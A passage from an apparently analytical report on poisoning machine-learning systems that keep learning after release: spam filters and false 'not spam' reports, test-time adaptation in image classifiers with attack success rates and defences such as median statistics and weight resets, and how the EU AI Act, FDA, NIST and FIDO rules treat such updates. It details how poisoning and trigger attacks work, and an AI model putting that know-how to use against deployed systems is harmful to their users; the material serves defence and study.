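The value *g* rises with the threshold. The filter sets its lower threshold where *g* is 0.05 and its upper one where *g* is 0.95. Another version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

Under dictionary attacks, the filter then never marked legitimate mail as spam, and was unsure about only a moderate share of it. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the training mail. This is probably because the attack pushed legitimate messages so close to the top of the scale that hardly any spam scored clearly above them. Users would get their legitimate mail but have to sort out the spam themselves, which is roughly the goal of a spammer trying to make them abandon the filter.

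The researchers did not report testing this defence against focused attacks, and there is little reason to expect it to work. A focused attack raises the spam score of one expected message above those of other legitimate messages, so a threshold that suits the rest of the mail won't return that message to the inbox.

The filter in the 2018 mixture-model study keeps the attack messages but stops them from affecting its description of ordinary spam. It can divide spam into two groups with different word frequencies. In the tests, the attack messages ended up almost entirely in the second group, and the description of ordinary spam hardly changed. However, these attack messages were numerous and similar to one another, and a few focused messages might not form their own group.

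### False reports to Gmail

Nelson's dissertation reproduces messages his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010 that looked like real poisoning attempts. The messages consisted of strings of unrelated words, many of them rare, and some advertised nothing. He had not seen them in the numbers needed to poison a large service such as Gmail.

Elie Bursztein writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam" to train its filter to let similar messages through. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research, according to the programme note for his talk *How to Successfully Harness Machine Learning to Combat Fraud and Abuse*.

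Bursztein's account is good evidence that such attacks happen outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how well they work. He doesn't say whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail blocked, and his count can include only those that Google noticed.

These attackers wanted the filter to learn to treat spam as legitimate mail, as in Nelson's experiment with harmless text. They could make false "not spam" reports themselves, so they didn't have to fool an honest recipient. Such a report helps confirm that a message is legitimate only if the person making it is honest.

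Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A service can limit how many examples each account contributes, or give an account's later reports less weight. If the first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, 100 reports from one account together count as about five.

Such limits encourage attackers to use more accounts, which makes an attack more expensive but still possible. If a filter learns from a million reports a week and accepts at most ten from each account, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to supply 1% of the reports. Bursztein describes active black markets in accounts and internet addresses, and says that limits on how often people can use a service helped create them.

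He also warns that competitors and others may file false reports against legitimate senders. A service should check whether such reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before it penalises anyone. He says Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who skews one of them still has to get past the others.

### Checks before a new filter goes live

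Because a large filter retrains in batches, its operator can test each new version before relying on it. Bursztein suggests comparing how the new and current versions classify mail. In a dark launch, the new version classifies the same live mail as the current one, but the operator doesn't act on its results. In an A/B test, the operator applies its results to a small fraction of the mail, and in a backtest, the new version classifies past mail. Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new version must classify accurately before release. He doesn't say which of these checks Gmail used.

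Testing a whole retrained filter takes far less computation than testing every message, and it measures the combined effect of many small changes. If an attacker split a dictionary into short messages, each one might pass Nelson's test, but the resulting filter would misclassify legitimate mail in the golden dataset.

Comparing each version only with the previous one lets an attacker poison the filter slowly. If an operator tolerates a weekly rise of 1% in the amount of spam let through, that amount can grow by about two thirds in a year without triggering an alarm. A fixed golden dataset limits the total change but goes out of date, like the network detector's reference requests. Somebody has to keep adding new examples from a source the attacker can't influence.

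Focused attacks are likely to pass these checks too. If a retrained filter blocks one company's bids but otherwise works normally, the change won't be noticeable among millions of other verdicts, and the golden dataset won't contain the bids.

### One filter for everybody

A large mail service may learn from millions of people, which reduces each person's influence. In a personal filter trained on 1,000 messages, ten attack messages make up 1% of the data. In a shared filter trained on ten million, the attacker would need about 100,000 to reach 1%.

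Dilution offers less protection against a spammer who writes to everybody, because if his messages make up 1% of each user's mail, they also make up 1% of the combined mail. It also protects rare words poorly. Suppose the shared filter scores words as SpamBayes does and is trained on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. If a small company's name has appeared in 200 legitimate messages and no spam, an attacker who sends 2,000 messages containing the name raises its score from almost 0 to 0.91, even though his messages are only 0.02% of the training data. One word is seldom enough to block a message, but every user's mail about that company now looks more like spam.

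Personal filters make it harder to attack many people at once. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) points out that each user trains the filter on different mail, so no single word has the same effect on every victim. An attack on a shared filter affects all its users, including people the attacker has never written to. The attacker can also open an account and send himself test messages to see whether the attack worked. Bursztein therefore recommends limiting how often anyone can test a filter and revealing as little as possible about its verdicts.

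The operator of a shared filter can see patterns that no single user could, such as thousands of accounts reporting the same message as "not spam" within an hour. The operator can also restore the filter's previous version for everyone at once. But users of a shared filter, unlike a phone's owner, depend on the operator to notice and undo any poisoning.

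## Image classifiers that adapt to each batch of new inputs

The operator of a mail filter can test a retrained version before relying on it, but some image classifiers adapt to new images while classifying them, which leaves no time for such a test. A network trained on clear photographs does badly on images that are foggy, noisy or taken with a new camera, and nobody can label images on the spot to retrain it. Test-time adaptation adjusts a small part of the network using the unlabelled images.

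Adapting to new inputs can make a classifier much more accurate. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories. It classified 93.00% of the original photographs correctly, but only 64.80% of those with artificial fog and 19.20% of those with very low contrast. After the network adapted to 40 batches of 200 similar images, its accuracy rose to 85.40% in fog and 84.27% at low contrast.

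Cong and colleagues mention driving and medical diagnosis as uses, but the experiments described here used research datasets, chiefly CIFAR-10-C (small images in ten categories) and ImageNet-C (larger images in a thousand categories). Both consist of ordinary photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects.

### Recomputing the batch statistics

An image network works in layers. Each layer measures many features, such as how strongly an edge shows at some point in the image, and passes the numbers on. Many networks rescale every feature between layers, a step called batch normalisation:

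*z*′ = *γ* · (*z* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*.

Here *z* is the raw value of the feature, *μ* is its mean, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *γ* and *β* are weights learned in training. An ordinary network always uses the *μ* and *σ* of its training images. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation recomputes them from the current batch:

*μ* = (1/*N*) Σ *z* and *σ*² = (1/*N*) Σ (*z* − *μ*)²,

where *N* is the number of values of that feature in the batch.

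Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in clear training images, and the edge of a road sign produced a value of 4, two standard deviations above the mean. If fog halves all these numbers, the edge now produces 2, which is average by the training statistics. The foggy batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so by its statistics the edge is still two standard deviations above the mean.

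Suppose an attacker supplies 20 of the 200 images in the foggy batch, and each produces a value of 6. The mean rises from 1 to 1.5 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 1.6, so the edge of the sign is only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. The next layer therefore receives a different number, even though the image of the sign hasn't changed. In the network detector, an acceptance radius limited how far any one point could pull the mean, but here the only limit is what valid pixels can produce.

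### Lowering the entropy of predictions

The second common mechanism changes weights. A classifier gives each category *j* a probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, and the entropy of these probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>j</sub>* log *p<sub>j</sub>*,

measures how uncertain the prediction is. If the network gives "stop sign" 60% and "speed limit" 40%, the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. A method called Tent recomputes the batch statistics, then moves *γ* and *β* a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy of the batch:

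*γ* ← *γ* − *η* · ∂*H*/∂*γ*, and likewise for *β*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. The idea is that a network suited to its images tends to be confident about them. If the sign is really a speed limit, though, the step makes the network more confident in its mistake.

Both mechanisms are forms of self-update, since the network learns from inputs with no outside check. But there is no template, owner or match score, and the basic methods learn from every image they receive. The attacker usually wants the classifier to mislabel other people's images, rather than accept his own. Damage from recomputed statistics ends with the batch, but changes to *γ* and *β* affect everyone who uses the classifier afterwards.

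Tent can make a classifier less accurate even without an attacker. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on a sequence of different corruptions from CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 categories. The error rate was 60.25%, compared with 46.23% for the same network without adaptation.

### Malicious images in the same batch

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) believed they were the first to show that an attacker could exploit the batch statistics. They imagined a classifier that processes 200 images at a time, some of them from an attacker. The attacker picks somebody else's image and a wrong category for it, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of his own images, calculating each time which changes would push the victim's image towards that category.

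When the classifier recomputed its statistics on ImageNet-C, five malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded in 80.80% of trials, and ten succeeded in 99.47%. CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack, with ten malicious images succeeding in 25.87% of trials and 40 in 92.80%. Adding Tent's weight changes hardly reduced the success rate on ImageNet-C, where ten images still succeeded in 98.67% of trials.

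The attacker could also aim to cause errors across the whole batch. With 20 malicious images per batch, Tent's error rate on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 45.45% to 75.01%. He could also make an attack on a single image harder to notice. In one test on CIFAR-10-C, he chose the malicious images so that accuracy on the rest of the batch fell by only about 2 percentage points, and the attack on his target image still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

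Wu and colleagues' figures describe a worst case, because this attacker knows the current weights and sees every image in the batch, including the victim's. They give a malicious insider as an example and acknowledge that other attackers would find this information hard to get.

### Poisoned images sent in advance

The attacker in Cong and colleagues' paper knows much less. He knows which adaptation method the classifier uses and has images similar to its training data, but he can't see its weights or outputs. He trains a substitute network, crafts images that confuse it, and sends them to the real classifier, hoping they will confuse it too.

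The paper's best-known result is a fall in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% after only ten poisoned images. This result is for DUA, which keeps a running mean and variance and updates them with one image at a time, although the paper's introduction attributes the result to a different method. Images with random noise added are enough to attack DUA.

At the researchers' settings, the first image counts for about 10% of the new statistics, and each later image counts for less, down to a minimum of 0.5%. Together, these weights mean that after ten images, the training data accounts for less than half of the statistics. An attacker who sends the first ten images after release therefore has far more influence than one who starts later.

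Tent was much harder to poison. After 40 batches containing only poisoned images, 8,000 in all, its accuracy had fallen by 12.53 percentage points on foggy images and 15.20 on low-contrast images. When poisoned batches made up about a fifth of the stream, accuracy fell by between 2.90 and 11.60 points, depending on the type of image.

Clean images also repaired the damage. When DUA received 500 of them after the attack, its accuracy on blurred images returned to about 66%, whether the attacker had sent 50 poisoned images or 500. When the 500 clean images came before 500 poisoned ones, accuracy ended at 44.43%. Old images lose their influence on DUA much as they do with a finite window, whether they came from the attacker or from genuine users.

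### An attacker who sees only his own images

Su and colleagues argue that the earlier studies exaggerated the danger. An attacker on a shared service normally can't see other people's images. He also can't see the current weights, which change with every batch, although he may know the original ones if the operator started from a publicly available network. And he can't count on sending all his images before anybody else does.

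An attacker who has the victim's image can calculate what will push it into the wrong category, but without it he must do damage that carries over to images he has never seen. To exploit the recomputed statistics, he also needs his images to be in the same batch as the victim's. Su and colleagues placed poisoned batches between ordinary ones, so the poisoning could do harm only through lasting changes to the classifier.

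They adapted Wu and colleagues' attack to these conditions and let the attacker supply half of all the images. Tent's error rate rose only from 19.72% to 26.04% on CIFAR-10-C and from 63.49% to 67.18% on ImageNet-C. The original attack had added nearly 30 points on ImageNet-C when the attacker supplied a tenth of the images. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different severities of corruption and the adapted attack had to rely on the original weights.

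Hiding the weights protects the classifier less. When Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, gave an attacker the whole batch but only the original weights, his success rate against Tent on CIFAR-10-C fell from 72.36% to 53.73%. Su and colleagues' attacker does better by training a copy of the classifier on the probabilities it returns for his own images. In one test, he raised Tent's error rate to 38.09% with the original weights alone, 54.07% with the copy and 56.75% with the real weights. A service that returned only the category name would make copying harder.

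Su and colleagues then designed a stronger attack for these conditions. Ordinary attack images have unusual features inside the network, so learning from them has little effect on how it handles normal images. The new attack keeps the features of each poisoned image close to those of a normal one. One version of the attack left Tent's error rate almost unchanged at 20.22% without this constraint, and adding the constraint raised it to the 54.07% already mentioned.

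The attack has two versions. Uncertain poison makes the network spread its prediction over all the wrong categories. Confident poison makes it predict one wrong category with high confidence, and balances these predictions across categories so that none becomes suspiciously common. The table gives the percentage error rates on other users' images.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C: no attack | Uncertain poison | Confident poison | ImageNet-C: no attack | Uncertain poison | Confident poison |
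|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.81 | – | – | 82.08 | – | – |
| Tent | 19.72 | 73.86 | 54.07 | 63.49 | 78.03 | 68.04 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 24.56 | 26.80 | 61.26 | 72.58 | 64.31 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 17.54 | 18.12 | 63.02 | 63.84 | 66.40 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 17.00 | 19.06 | 53.42 | 57.72 | 57.10 |

SAR filters out uncertain images and looks for weights that can change slightly without doing much harm. CoTTA averages its weights over time, compares altered copies of each image and randomly resets some weights to their original values. ROID gives less influence to uncertain or repetitive predictions and keeps blending its weights with the original ones.

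The paper's claim that adaptation is more robust than people believed holds for CoTTA and ROID, which lost at most about 4 points to these attacks, but not for Tent, whose error rate on CIFAR-10-C ended far above the unadapted network's. On ImageNet-C, every method in the table still did better under these attacks than the network that never adapted, so turning adaptation off would have hurt performance more than the attacks did.

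The attacker's knowledge is realistic, but his power is not. Few people could supply half of a busy service's images, as he does, and he can change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which is easy to see. Sending the same number of poisoned images in a short burst made little difference. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error rate under uncertain poison was 36.25% when the poisoned batches were evenly spaced and 36.78% when they came in a burst.

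### Medians in place of means

Bose and colleagues' certificates for online learners don't yet cover deep networks, so the evidence for the defences comes from testing them against known attacks. Park and colleagues' defence, MedBN, replaces the mean *μ* of each feature with the median, the middle value in the batch. If *m* of *n* values each lie *L* above the genuine mean, they move the overall mean by *mL*/*n*, which has no limit if *L* has none. The median stays within the range of the genuine values as long as these form a majority.

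In the foggy batch, the attacker's 20 values all lie above the 180 genuine ones. This moves the median from the 50th percentile of the genuine values to about the 56th, however extreme the attacker's values are. If 80 of the 200 values are malicious, the median moves to about the 83rd percentile, so the protection weakens well before the attacker has a majority.

Park and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' attack on a chosen image and gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The table shows results for classifiers that recompute statistics on batches of 200 images without changing their weights.

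| Collection | Malicious images | Attack success with means | With medians | Error without attack, means | With medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83.91% | 19.16% | 14.92% | 15.19% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 91.78% | 2.80% | 40.08% | 40.77% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.78% | 0.36% | 66.62% | 69.55% |

Using medians instead of means made performance in ordinary use 0.3 to 2.9 points worse. That loss is well worth accepting if attacks are a serious possibility, though on ImageNet-C every user loses about 3 points whether or not anybody attacks. With 80 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in 38.27% of trials with medians, compared with 99.47% with means. When the attacker tried to raise the overall error rate on ImageNet-C, the rate with medians was 69.74%, almost the same as without an attack.

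The theorem covers only the centre of the values. MedBN still uses a mean to calculate their spread,

*ρ*² = mean of (*z* − median)²,

and an attacker can inflate this as easily as before. In the foggy batch, if the genuine values follow a bell curve, the edge of the sign would be about 0.6 standard deviations above the median, better than 0.3 but far from 2. The good results suggest that a network copes better with a wrong spread, which shrinks all the values together, than with a wrong centre. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread. It gave strong protection but reduced ordinary accuracy substantially.

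### Filtering uncertain images

Several adaptation methods ignore images whose predictions have high entropy, which works against an attacker who sends images that confuse the network. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error rate under such an attack was 73.86%. A strict filter that kept only images the network was roughly 98% sure about reduced it to 35.86%.

Poisoned images designed to get confident predictions pass the filter, so filtering reduced the error rate only from 54.07% to 46.24%. Park and colleagues found the same weakness with Wu and colleagues' attack, whose images tended to produce low-entropy predictions even though they weren't designed to pass a filter. When 20% of the images in a batch were malicious, at least 15% of those left after filtering were still malicious.

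Filtering also limits adaptation in ordinary use. A strict filter excludes high-entropy images, which include those that look least like the training data, so the classifier learns least from the conditions that made adaptation necessary. Strict update thresholds had the same drawback for face and typing templates.

Su and colleagues got better results when they also required the network to give consistent predictions for an image and slightly altered copies of it. Adding this requirement to the filter reduced the error rate to 24.01% for confident poison and 20.05% for uncertain poison, close to Tent's 19.72% without an attack. The researchers suggest that altering an image undoes some of the attacker's careful pixel changes. Checking the copies requires extra computation for every image.

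Cong and colleagues tried cleaning images before use by reducing the number of colours, resizing and padding at random, and applying JPEG compression, but their poisoned images still did damage. They also trained a network on attack images in advance. In their results this prevented the fall in accuracy, although their introduction lists it among the defences that failed. It also lowered accuracy in ordinary use and made training take about 13 times as long.

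### Limiting the size of each step

An operator can limit how much any one batch changes the statistics. Wu and colleagues mixed the batch mean with the training mean,

*μ* = *τ* · *μ*<sub>training</sub> + (1 − *τ*) · *μ*<sub>batch</sub>,

and did the same for the variance. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to suffer only when *τ* exceeded 0.6. At that setting, together with a network trained to resist manipulated images, 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time. Larger numbers could still succeed often. When Park and colleagues tested a version of this defence on an ordinary network, the attack succeeded in 32.18% of trials on ImageNet-C, far more often than with medians.

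A running average takes most of its value from earlier batches instead of the training data. When Park and colleagues kept 80% of the old statistics at each step, the attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded in 18.18% of trials, about as often as with medians. Combining the running average with medians reduced this to 8.67%. However, a running average adapts slowly when conditions change. If fog arrives suddenly and the network keeps 80% of the old statistics at each step, about a third of the average still comes from clear weather after five foggy batches.

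The same method can slow down changes to weights. Su and colleagues kept a second copy of the network that moved only 0.1% of the way towards the adapted one at each update, and they used it to supervise the adapted network's learning. At that rate, the copy takes 693 updates to absorb half of a lasting change, so a short attack has little time to affect it. Adding this second network to the filter and the altered copies lowered the error rate under confident poison from 24.01% to 20.22%.

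A classifier whose weights change slowly can still adapt well, because its batch statistics can respond to fog immediately and the weights can follow later. Without an attack, CoTTA, which uses a slowly updated copy of the weights, had a lower error rate than Tent on all three collections. On ImageNet-C, though, its advantage was only half a point, and ROID's error rate was almost 10 points lower than either of theirs.

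### Returning to the original weights

The classifier's original weights can serve as an anchor, as permanent enrolment scans do for a face template. Most simply, the operator can restore these weights at fixed intervals. An attack can then build up only between resets, even if nobody detects it.

Cong and colleagues tested TTT, which turns each new image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and adjusts the network until it recognises these rotations better. TTT classified 73.93% of foggy images correctly when it started afresh for every image, and 81.9% after learning from 1,000 other foggy images. These results suggest that resetting after every image would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points in fog, and 4.4 at low contrast.

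Less frequent resets keep more of the benefit of adapting but leave more time for an attack. Fifty poisoned images lowered TTT's accuracy on blurred images from about 64% to 30.87%, so a reset every 1,000 images would come too late to prevent this. Resetting DUA could help an attacker if it also restored the high weight given to the first few images, because he could send his ten noisy images just after the reset. Random reset times would make that harder.

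Resetting the model does not stop Wu and colleagues' attack, because the attack takes effect within a single batch. The classifier needs defences for both its batch statistics and its weights.

Su and colleagues tested a gradual reset, in which each weight has a 1% chance of returning to its original value at every update. About half of the weights return within 69 updates. On its own, the reset lowered the error rate from 54.07% to 29.68% under confident poison and from 73.86% to 50.68% under uncertain poison. When it was added to the filter, altered copies and slow averaging, the error rates rose slightly, to 20.41% and 20.30%. Those defences had already brought errors close to the level without an attack, so the reset had little room to lower them further.

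### Triggers planted after release

Most of these tests measured errors over many images or on one image in the current batch. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes the classifier fail only on images carrying a trigger, while its other predictions look normal. The attacker plants the trigger through images submitted after the classifier's release. Lahrech and colleagues' attack on typing networks also used a trigger, but it required tampering with the training data.

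The paper argues that earlier attacks were easy to notice because they harmed all images or whole categories. This overlooks Wu and colleagues' hidden attack on a single image, although the malicious inputs in that attack had to be in the same batch as the target image. A fixed set of test images would probably miss a trigger attack, just as a mail provider's golden dataset would miss a focused attack. The low error rates of CoTTA and ROID under Su and colleagues' attacks don't show that these methods would resist a trigger attack.

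*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends poisoning to federated systems, in which many participants' devices adapt a jointly trained model to their own data. It repeats the finding from 2023 that a few poisoned images can substantially degrade an adapting classifier. That is still a fair description for DUA just after release, or when the attacker can see the whole batch. Su and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who sees only his own images may be unable to do the same to methods like CoTTA and ROID, even by poisoning half of the stream.

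## Rules for classifiers that keep learning after release

Several laws and certification schemes now have provisions for classifiers that change in use, but few of them cover the systems in the earlier sections, and even fewer require anyone to test a classifier after it has changed. Nobody requires developers to choose CoTTA or ROID over Tent, or to anchor a phone's template, although laws and certification schemes could.

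### Feedback loops and poisoning in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of its technical duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. Article 15 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph requires makers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations.

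Suppose station cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and the software adds every picture it accepts as a match to the wanted person's template. Even without an attacker, the software may wrongly accept a bystander, whose picture then enters the template and makes the software more likely to accept him again. Orrù and colleagues observed the same effect when other people's pictures accumulated in self-updating templates.

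The fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and inputs designed to make the system err.

The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. The data Tent uses to adjust *γ* and *β* meets that definition. A scan added to a template under the nearest-sample rule arguably doesn't, because the system only stores it. This seldom matters, since the Act also covers inputs designed to cause an error, and a crafted scan is one. But if a man gets his own undisguised face into somebody else's template, he hasn't crafted an input, and only the general duty to resist attempts to alter the system would cover the attack.

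Neither paragraph sets a number, such as a largest permitted attack share or a longest time between resets.

### Changes that the maker determines in advance

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after any substantial modification. A system that learns every day might need constant reassessment under this rule, so the Act exempts changes that the maker determined in advance, at the first assessment, and described in detail in the technical documentation. The description must include the technical measures that keep the system compliant as it changes.

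This is a legal version of a bounded update, but the maker sets the bounds. One maker might write that templates will adapt to changes in appearance, which would cover almost any update, including a poisoned one. Another might write that no template may move more than half an acceptance radius from its enrolment data, and that the false accept rate on a fixed set of faces must stay below one in 100,000. Somebody could check whether a system keeps to the second description. Whoever assesses the system has to decide whether the first is detailed enough. For biometric systems, the assessor can be the maker itself if it follows the official European standards.

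### Which biometric systems count as high-risk

The Act as adopted in 2024 lists three biometric uses as high-risk: identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, and recognising their emotions. It excludes one-to-one verification used only to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, and its preamble gives unlocking a device as an example. Face ID, Windows Hello and a typing check on a password are therefore outside Articles 15 and 43.

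Mail filters are not on the high-risk list either. The list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a network anomaly detector would normally not be high-risk. An image classifier may be high-risk, depending on the product that contains it.

Excluding verification makes sense if the main worry is surveillance, since a phone that learns the wrong face mostly harms its owner. It also means that Article 15 does not require resistance to poisoning in the products whose ways of learning from users are best documented.

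These duties don't yet apply, even to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It appears as Regulation 2026/1744 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

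Under the Act, makers should also monitor their products after sale. According to a passage in the preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, monitoring lets makers deal sooner with new risks from systems that keep learning. The same passage exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces. Police are among the most likely users of remote identification, so the maker of a watchlist system may not be able to see the pictures that would reveal a poisoned template.

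### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

US rules for medical devices cover planned changes in more detail. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve most diagnostic software before sale, and a significant change can require a new application. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, a maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The first final guidance on these plans dates from 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August.

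A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: a description of the planned changes, an explanation of how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and an assessment of their impact. The maker can then release the covered updates without a new application, but must carry them out exactly as planned, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* stresses.

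In an invented example, the FDA authorises a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. It finds 94% of the 200 bleeds in a test set. The plan allows the maker to retrain it twice a year on scans from new machines, without changing its purpose. Each new version has to find at least 92% of the bleeds in the same test set and raise no more false alarms than the original. If a retrained version finds only 91%, the maker can't release it under the plan. Hospitals keep the old version while the maker tries again or submits a new application.

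Like Bursztein's golden dataset, this fixed standard keeps small losses from adding up over many updates. But a medical device maker can't relax its limits at will, unlike a mail provider, which chooses its own.

A plan of this kind would catch poisoning that made the program worse in general, but it could easily miss poisoning that affected only a few cases. Suppose somebody slips mislabelled scans into the retraining data so that the program overlooks one rare kind of bleed. If two of the 200 test scans show that kind, the score falls by one point to 93%, and the new version passes. A plan could guard against this by setting a separate limit for each kind of bleed, though two scans are far too few to measure how well the program detects the rare kind.

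Plans can also cover changes that the software makes itself. Under the guidance, makers should state whether the software will install changes automatically or only after a person has reviewed them, and whether all devices will change alike or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients. Local adaptation makes each hospital's copy a different classifier, so one central test no longer covers them all. Each copy would have to test itself before switching to a new version. Tent leaves no time for such a test, so a plan for it would have to limit the changes another way, such as by restoring the original weights every hour.

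### NIST's rule on updating templates

The US standards agency NIST directly addresses template updates in guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues. The guidelines apply to people who sign in to government systems over a network. They cover the use of a face or fingerprint on a phone to release the key for such a sign-in, but not how the phone itself unlocks.

*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of NIST's guidelines, lets a system update the template with samples from sign-ins to compensate for changes in the user. The system must erase the samples and anything derived from them immediately after the update. It must also limit the time allowed for adaptation. NIST doesn't set an update threshold, require a second factor for an update, or state that the sample must have matched the template.

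The time limit could restrict how long after enrolment a template may keep changing. A 90-day limit would stop an attacker who first got hold of the device in the fourth month from poisoning the template, but the template would also stop adapting to changes in its owner's face. Alternatively, the limit could restrict how long the system may hold a sample while computing the update, which would protect privacy but not prevent poisoning. This second reading is at least plausible because the limit comes straight after the rule on erasing samples.

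NIST gives no figure for the limit under either reading. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara, which certifies identity services, has turned the guidelines into criteria that assessors can check. An assessor can check that a limit exists, but a limit of ten years would satisfy NIST's wording as well as one of ten days.

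Some of NIST's other rules would hinder a poisoner indirectly. Face recognition must include a check for fakes, which would get in the way of the printed pictures that the Cagliari group proposed. After five failures in a row, the system must impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must switch biometrics off. These limits rise to ten and 100 if the system has a good enough check for fakes. As with Face ID's limit, a single success resets the count.

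NIST requires a false match rate no higher than one in 10,000 in every demographic group, against impostors who make no effort to deceive. It doesn't state whether testers should measure the rate on a fresh template or an adapted one, and refers them to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, for the method.

### How FIDO laboratories test an adapted template

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes signing in without passwords, requires a test after adaptation. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out how independent laboratories certify the fingerprint, face and other biometric components of sign-in devices. The maker must disclose whether the component updates its templates after successful matches, and how many correct matches it needs before it is fully trained. Participants enrol and complete that many matches, then the laboratory switches off the updates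 and measures the error rates.

To find the false accept rate, the laboratory compares each participant's recorded attempts with everyone else's trained template. This would reveal a template that had become too permissive through ordinary use, as happened with Giot and colleagues' growing window. A test of fresh templates would miss that fault.

Switching the updates off is good experimental practice, because otherwise each impostor's attempt could alter the template that the next one faced, and the result would depend on the order of the attempts. But it also means that only the owner can influence the template, so the experiment can't measure an attacker's influence, as a test for poisoning would have to.

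The training may also be limited. The maker chooses the number of matches, and FIDO warns that lengthy training may make the test more expensive. Participants may do everything in one visit, with the same haircut and in the same light, so the trained template may differ little from a fresh one. The template on a phone in daily use may have adapted to months of beards, hats and bad lighting. ISO/IEC 19795-1 advises only that some use between enrolment and testing "may be appropriate" for systems that adapt, and FIDO repeats this advice. NIST's reference to that standard therefore doesn't clearly oblige anyone to test an adapted template.

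Training on correct matches also leaves out updates confirmed by a passcode, which on an iPhone begin with a failed match. FIDO's instructions mention only updates after successful matches. The participants differ from the people in the family cases, because the requirements call for adults only and advise laboratories to leave out identical twins.

A poisoned template would hardly change the average false accept rate. FIDO illustrates its statistics with 245 participants who make five attempts each, which gives 245 × 5 × 244 = 298,900 comparisons between different people. With 23 scattered false accepts, a component just reaches the limit of one in 10,000, including the margin for chance that FIDO requires. If one of the 245 templates has learned another participant's face and accepts all five of that person's attempts, it adds only five false accepts, and an otherwise good component would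 still pass. FIDO cautions in the same document that the false accept rate gives no information about dedicated attacks.

FIDO's requirements are inconsistent about which certification levels require an error rate of one in 10,000. The summary table lists levels 1+ and 2+, but a later paragraph lists levels 2 and 2+. The table must be right, because level 2 requires only 25 participants, who form 300 pairs. Even with no errors, FIDO's formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of 1.61/300, or about one in 190.

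Laboratories separately test resistance to 14 kinds of fake. A component may accept each kind in at most 7% of attempts at the stricter levels and 15% at the other levels. These limits may be adequate for a template that never changes. If the component learns from what it accepts, one accepted fake could be enough to poison the template, as it often was against the nearest-sample rule in the Oxford experiment. An attacker with five independent attempts has a 30% chance of at least one success at the 7% limit, and a 56% chance at the 15% limit. FIDO's rate counts each accepted fake as one error, regardless of any change it caused in the template.

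### Common Criteria and a European draft

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of computer products. It has a module for biometric unlocking of phones and other mobile devices, a use that the EU's high-risk list excludes. The latest draft, Biometrics iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), groups its requirements under enrolment, verification, detection of fakes, data processing and template protection. No heading covers changes to a template after enrolment, so any rule on updates would have to come under one of those.

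The accompanying test method, Common Criteria's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022), relies on the developer's own report for error rates. Tests with fakes are optional and use only artificial objects, so they would never include a brother's bare face.

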